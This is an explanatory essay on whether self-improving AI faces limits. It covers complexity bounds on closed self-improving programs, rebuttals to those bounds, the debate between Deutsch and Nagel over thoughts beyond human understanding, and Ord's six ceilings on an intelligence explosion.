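One mathematical result seems to rule out self-improvement by a machine that receives nothing from outside. It defines complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, as the length of the shortest program that produces something. If a program takes no input and makes no random choices, we can reproduce its exact state after t steps from just the original program and the number t. Writing down t takes about log₂(t) bits, so the program's complexity can grow by at most roughly that much.

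A trillion steps add about 40 bits. Even 10^120 steps, the most Lloyd calculates the whole universe could have performed so far, add only about 400 bits, or 50 characters of plain text.

In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, applied this idea to a series of programs that each write a better successor. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's proof that the complexity of the nth program grows at most with the logarithm of n, and takes it to imply that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

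That doesn't follow, because complexity is not the same as knowledge or ability. Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity and Intelligence* that random noise has the highest complexity, so a machine could raise its complexity by storing random bits without becoming more capable. A short program that simulated a universe with simple laws might eventually contain whole civilisations, with all their science, and still have a complexity of only a few hundred bits.

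AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a learning method, both easy to describe, and became superhuman at chess and Go without studying any human games. By the usual mathematical definitions, it gained almost no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that those definitions assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so such an observer would learn nothing from being told it. Anyone who can't do the calculation would learn a great deal, so calculation can create useful information for a mind with limited computing power.

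Yampolskiy's shorter argument also fails when time is limited. He argues that if a program cannot solve a problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can, then the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. Yudkowsky mocks this kind of reasoning as "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Even if we credit a program with everything its descendants can do, they may do in a minute what would have taken the original a million years.

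A closed system also needs some way to tell better outputs from worse ones. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect a model to improve if it only learns to reproduce its own outputs. AlphaZero could check whether it had won a game, and a program that searches for proofs can check each proof, but a closed system has no such test for a theory about disease.

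A related paper, *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), proves that a system's complexity can stably grow without limit only if no general method can predict the system's behaviour. The proof uses measures of complexity that give random noise a low score. The result makes undecidability look less like an obstacle to open-ended growth.

The bound on closed programs matters little for AI systems that learn from the world. A single photograph can supply millions of bits, thousands of times more than a closed program could add in the history of the universe. Some tasks do require that information. The forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that only a highly complex program can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

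### Whether there are thoughts no human could have

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch says he believes people have already crossed the last important threshold of intelligence, because they can create new explanations and can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He compares people to ordinary computers, each of which can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a machine can surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can increase their own by using computers.

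A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, including a superintelligent one. But an AI model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion calculations to produce a single piece of a word. At one calculation a second, that would take more than 6,000 years, and the person would have no idea what the numbers meant. Because carrying out a program does not require understanding it, Deutsch's claim also depends on the assumption that someone could always restate the machine's ideas in terms people can learn.

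The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some truths may be beyond human understanding. He imagined people who permanently had the minds of nine-year-olds. They could never understand general relativity, though it would still be true, and other beings might likewise understand truths that we cannot. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn suggested that one such truth might be the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

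Hutter, too, thinks that minds can differ in more than speed. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people more intelligent than dogs, and not simply because they are faster. He finds it plausible that this progression continues beyond people. Deutsch could reply that it ends with people because they are universal explainers and dogs are not. They therefore disagree about whether understanding has a final threshold, which comparing animals cannot settle.

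Examples can't easily settle whether some thoughts are beyond humans either, because a person who could explain such a thought would be having it. AI mathematics offers indirect evidence. Mathematicians can follow the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Sauer recognised his own favourite trick in OpenAI's proofs. This fits Deutsch's view, but the systems that produced these results may not be far enough beyond human ability to test it.

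Even if Deutsch's claim is true, it would not prevent an intelligence explosion. A machine that thought like a good scientist, but did ten years of thinking every day and never forgot anything, would be superior only in speed and memory. People might be able to understand each of its discoveries but still never catch up.

### Ceilings from the absolute to the local

An intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached any absolute limit. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, starting with the most fundamental:

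| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to experiment, can lose unfair games, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents |
| Available resources | The best possible machine can use only the matter and energy within reach |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program |
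| Training data | Some knowledge is missing from the data, such as things people know but can't put into words |
| Starting system | Weaknesses in the first AI may end the process early |

He objects that people discussing self-improvement sometimes assume the process would end only at the first of these, and so treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If a lower ceiling stops the process, two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels. Yampolskiy conjectures instead that all self-improving systems would eventually arrive at much the same design. But he makes exceptions, for example if intelligence has no upper limit, or if several equally simple programs reach the maximum.

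Yampolskiy also gives an example of the lowest ceiling. Some programs make other programs run faster, and a programmer can apply such a program to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it could make no further improvements. This program would never find a better design, but someone else might, so a stall at one of the lower ceilings need not be permanent. However, even a very capable machine could take years to replace silicon chips or collect new kinds of data.

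How close humans are to the limit depends on which limit is meant. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly and guess fair coin tosses as well as anything can. Machines have done better than people at chess and hurricane forecasting, so human performance there was below the limit. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 calculations a second. Even if each calculation counts as thousands of simple operations, that is about 20 orders of magnitude less than Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter.

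Nobody knows how large a difference in intelligence that gap in computing power would produce. The brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, while a data centre has neither restriction. But even Hutter, who doubts that people are near the maximum, considers the possibility that machines with enormous computing power but no better access to the world than people have would be more intelligent than people, though not incomprehensibly so.
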